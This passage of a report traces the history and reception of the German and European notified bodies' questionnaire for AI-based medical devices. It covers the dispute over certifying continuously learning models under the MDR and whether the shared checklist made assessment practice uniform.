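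IG-NB kept revising the questionnaire. The University of Marburg's *Begleitliteratur zur tabellarischen Übersicht*, a bibliography on AI in medical devices, lists a June 2022 edition under the German title, without a version number. The last edition IG-NB issued alone was Version 5.1, whose date is not known. IG-NB and Team-NB replaced it with the joint questionnaire on 14 November 2024 and restarted the numbering at Version 1.

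According to its preliminary remarks, the joint questionnaire responds to a call from the Medical Device Coordination Group. In August 2022 the group published MDCG 2022-14, a position paper on the limited capacity of notified bodies during the move to the MDR and IVDR. In section 16, it called on notified bodies to develop common guidance to help manufacturers applying for certification. Team-NB (2024) repeated this explanation when it announced the questionnaire and added that a comprehensive revision would address the specific requirements of the AI Act.

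The request may be why the German and European associations joined forces. It can't be the reason for the first edition, which was published 21 months earlier, or for the June 2022 edition, which was published two months earlier.

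## How was the first edition received, and what was disputed?

No reaction to the first edition from a manufacturer, start-up or trade association between 2020 and 2022 has been found, though trade magazines or the circulars of industry associations such as SPECTARIS and ZVEI may contain some. This does not show that manufacturers approved of the questionnaire. A company waiting for a certificate has little reason to criticise its assessor's questions in public, and manufacturers were also dealing with the change to the MDR in those years.

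The closest thing to an industry comment on the questionnaire is a 2021 response to the draft AI Act by BVMed, the German association of medical technology companies. BVMed complained that the "jungle of standards" was about to become even harder to get through, and feared that each new series of AI standards would make it more laborious to follow the state of the art. It added that established safety standards also influence how much care the law expects of a manufacturer in a liability case. In that passage, BVMed neither criticised IG-NB's checklist as one more document to read nor welcomed it as a guide to the standards. It wanted the detailed requirements for AI devices to be in harmonised standards, which an association of notified bodies cannot issue.

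Helle (2020), in *Intelligente Medizinprodukte*, asked whether the existing legal framework for intelligent devices was still up to date. In May 2021, six months after IG-NB's release, members of parliament from the liberal FDP asked the federal government what it had done to prepare approval procedures for self-learning AI. In response to this question, the government's written answer, *Anpassung von Zulassungsverfahren an neue Gesundheitstechnologien* (Bundesregierung, 2021), discusses only how health apps qualify for reimbursement by insurers. Because the state does not approve devices itself, the question was left to the notified bodies.

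### Who recommended the questionnaire, and who used it

TÜV SÜD and the Johner Institute, which both recommend the questionnaire to manufacturers, helped to create it. TÜV SÜD's press release is undated and could refer to any edition from November 2020 onwards. The Johner Institute also writes that auditors and notified bodies use its own guideline to check devices, but gives no names or numbers.

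These recommendations are still some evidence of how the questionnaire was received, since TÜV SÜD's release shows that at least one large notified body supported the questions. The release does not show what manufacturers thought of them.

Better evidence of use comes from Bavaria. *AI meets Medtech*, a guide for small and medium-sized firms, takes its questions from IG-NB's Version 5.1. The innovation agency Bayern Innovativ produced the guide with the industry network Medical Valley and Bavaria's AI agency, and the state's economics ministry paid part of the cost. It appeared on 28 November 2024, two weeks after the joint questionnaire replaced Version 5.1.

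The guide also dates Version 5.1 to 3 December 2021. That date is hard to reconcile with the June 2022 edition in the University of Marburg's bibliography, unless IG-NB reissued the same text. If the December date is right, IG-NB went from Version 2 to Version 5.1 in thirteen months. Users may have asked for changes, but IG-NB is not known to have explained the revisions.

Bayern Innovativ and its partners condensed the questions into a table of about forty rows, with suggested evidence and practical tips. One question is why AI is better than methods without it, a criterion that Johner and Molnar had already set in 2019. The firm should support its answer with published literature or, failing that, a study, and should keep checking the claim after the device is on sale. According to another row, preparing data collection can take 10 to 20 months, so a start-up that first reads the questions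 shortly before its audit will be too late.

According to the guide, auditors ask these questions, in this or a similar form, whenever the product file describes an AI component, and the file must contain documented answers to all the questions that apply. IG-NB and Team-NB state in their joint questionnaire that its use is not mandatory, but a small firm preparing for its first AI audit will probably still treat the questions as compulsory.

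The guide is not fully independent of the notified bodies either, because one of its eight contributing experts worked for TÜV SÜD. The others included people from the manufacturer Brainlab and two university hospitals.

### Can a device that keeps learning get a certificate?

The clearest substantive dispute concerns continuously learning systems. In their joint 2024 questionnaire, IG-NB and Team-NB state that learning generally changes a device's performance after the notified body has examined its validation. If the change exceeds a threshold, it may count as significant and require a new conformity assessment. The notified bodies therefore do not currently consider devices "certifiable" if their models update themselves by learning in the field, unless the manufacturer takes measures to keep the device operating safely within the scope of its validation. They do not specify the threshold.

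It is unknown whether the 2020 edition already contained this position. The position probably did not come from the guideline, since Johner and Molnar had written criteria for continuously learning systems, which would have been of little use if nobody could certify such systems. In the oldest dated account, from 2023, the law firm Taylor Wessing reported that IG-NB considered such devices "in principle" not certifiable. The firm also reported that IG-NB would consider certifying fixed models, and would decide case by case on those that do not explain how they reach a result.

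The law firm mentioned no exception for devices that keep learning. IG-NB may have softened its position by 2024, but "in principle" may also be a translation of *grundsätzlich*, which in German legal usage means "as a rule" and allows exceptions.

Taylor Wessing objected to the consequences of IG-NB's reading of the law, not to the reading itself. A device that learned constantly would in theory need constant change notifications and perhaps repeated certification, which the firm called impracticable. Because field data could greatly improve the software, the firm thought the MDR would have to be adapted.

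A working group of German biomedical engineers thought that existing law might be enough. In VDE's *Marktzugang von kontinuierlich lernenden KI-Systemen in der Medizin* (2023), the group proposed an "anticipatory" conformity assessment for continuously learning systems. The manufacturer would describe the intended changes at the outset, and the notified body would assess them together with the device. Changes within that description would not need a new assessment. The MDR does not explicitly rule this out.

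acatech's *KI-Verordnung* (2025), which Budde, Hiltawsky and colleagues wrote for the German expert platform Lernende Systeme, supports this proposal. It reports, relying on the engineers' paper, that no continuously learning device had reached the EU market under the MDR, because such a system has no fixed state to certify. Budde and colleagues also concede serious risks. New data can make a model forget what it had learned, its future performance is only partly predictable, and the manufacturer must keep checking the quality of the incoming data.

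They therefore focus on updates in defined steps and leave aside models that change with every new case. They argue that stepwise updates can be effective because medical data change slowly. A model could also learn from real cases in the background, and doctors would use it only once it met certain criteria.

The United States already allows something similar. Under the FDA's change plans, an app that estimates the risk of sleep apnoea may use real-world data to adjust its algorithm and reduce false positives, but the plan cannot cover a new type of input data. According to the Johner Institute, the FDA created a device class in June 2026 for radiology software that comes with such a plan. Article 43 of the EU's AI Act likewise requires no new assessment for changes that the provider defined at the first one, but the Act does not replace the MDR.

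The associations of Germany's medical technology manufacturers (Verbände der medizintechnischen Industrie in Deutschland) were more cautious than Budde and colleagues. They sent the government a joint position after the EU adopted the AI Act. In its annex, *Erläuterung der vorgeschlagenen Maßnahmen*, they agree that device law does not exclude an anticipatory assessment, but they call it difficult, particularly for verification and validation, and ask for clarification of how it could work.

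The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The notified bodies make an exception for a learning device that stays within its validated scope, and an anticipatory assessment would define such a scope in advance. The refusal concerns devices that update themselves in the field, so it may not apply to many of the updates that Budde and colleagues have in mind. If a manufacturer collects field data, retrains the model on its own premises and releases a tested version, the model in use is fixed at any given time, and the only question is whether the change is significant.

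Budde and colleagues point out that the MDR does not define that term. They suggest distinguishing a new method from a mere extension of the training data. But they admit that more data can also make an important difference, for example if doctors changed the treatment while the data were being gathered.

It is harder to say whether anyone can validate a model that does not exist yet. Suppose (with invented figures) that the guideline's software for head CT scans retrains itself every week and installs the new version only if it detects the cancer in at least 190 of 200 fresh cancer scans, or 95%. A version with a true sensitivity of 90% has a 0.8% chance of passing. If all 52 versions in a year are that poor, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.992⁵², or about 34%.

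A stricter threshold would reduce this risk. Budde and colleagues suggest statistical process control, a set of methods from manufacturing for detecting when a process goes wrong, which can account for repeated checks. But the software would still need 200 new cancer scans every week. If 1% of scans show cancer, that means collecting 20,000 scans a week and establishing which ones show it. Few hospitals could supply that many, so the associations' worry about validation is well founded.

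The notified bodies' caution therefore seems right for devices that retrain themselves unsupervised, but it would be too broad if an assessor applied it to planned updates that the manufacturer tests first. Bayern Innovativ and its partners give firms similar advice, calling models that keep learning a regulatory challenge and suggesting that firms consider whether the product needs one. If the basic requirements stay the same, a firm may be able to manage changes as it would for other software, provided it validates each model and can identify the version in use.

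### Did a common checklist produce common practice?

The obvious test would be to give two notified bodies the same technical documentation and compare their findings. No such comparison appears to be public, and the indirect evidence is weak.

In November 2026, the Johner Institute's article on regulatory requirements still stated that notified bodies and authorities had not agreed on a uniform approach to machine learning. This is evidence about the situation in 2020, but only weak evidence about 2026. Almost the same sentence is in the article's version from around 2020, so the institute probably wrote it before the first edition came out. The institute has since revised the article dozens of times, and the sentence now appears alongside a recommendation of the questionnaire that notified bodies share.

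The article also contains a sharper remark about the modest results of working in back rooms without outside quality assurance. A version of this remark was already in the older text. A reader in 2026 might take it as criticism of IG-NB, but the institute names nobody in either text.

Four years after the first edition, Nguyen, Sohrabi and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Regulatory Requirements for Medical Devices Based on Artificial Intelligence* that the MDR still had no standardised regulations for AI devices, so manufacturers had to verify compliance independently. Their statement concerns the law, which no questionnaire could have changed, and does not show whether assessors differ.

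In their joint questionnaire, IG-NB and Team-NB call certification a case-by-case decision and do not promise uniform verdicts, so two assessors may still judge the same justification differently. The Bavarian guide advises firms to discuss some points with their own notified body before submitting anything, which is sensible whether or not the bodies differ.

Notified bodies seem most consistent on continuously learning systems, since none is known to have reached the EU market under the MDR. Even this consistency can't confidently be attributed to the questionnaire, because the MDR's rules on significant changes already bound every notified body before IG-NB published it, and some manufacturers may never have applied for certification.
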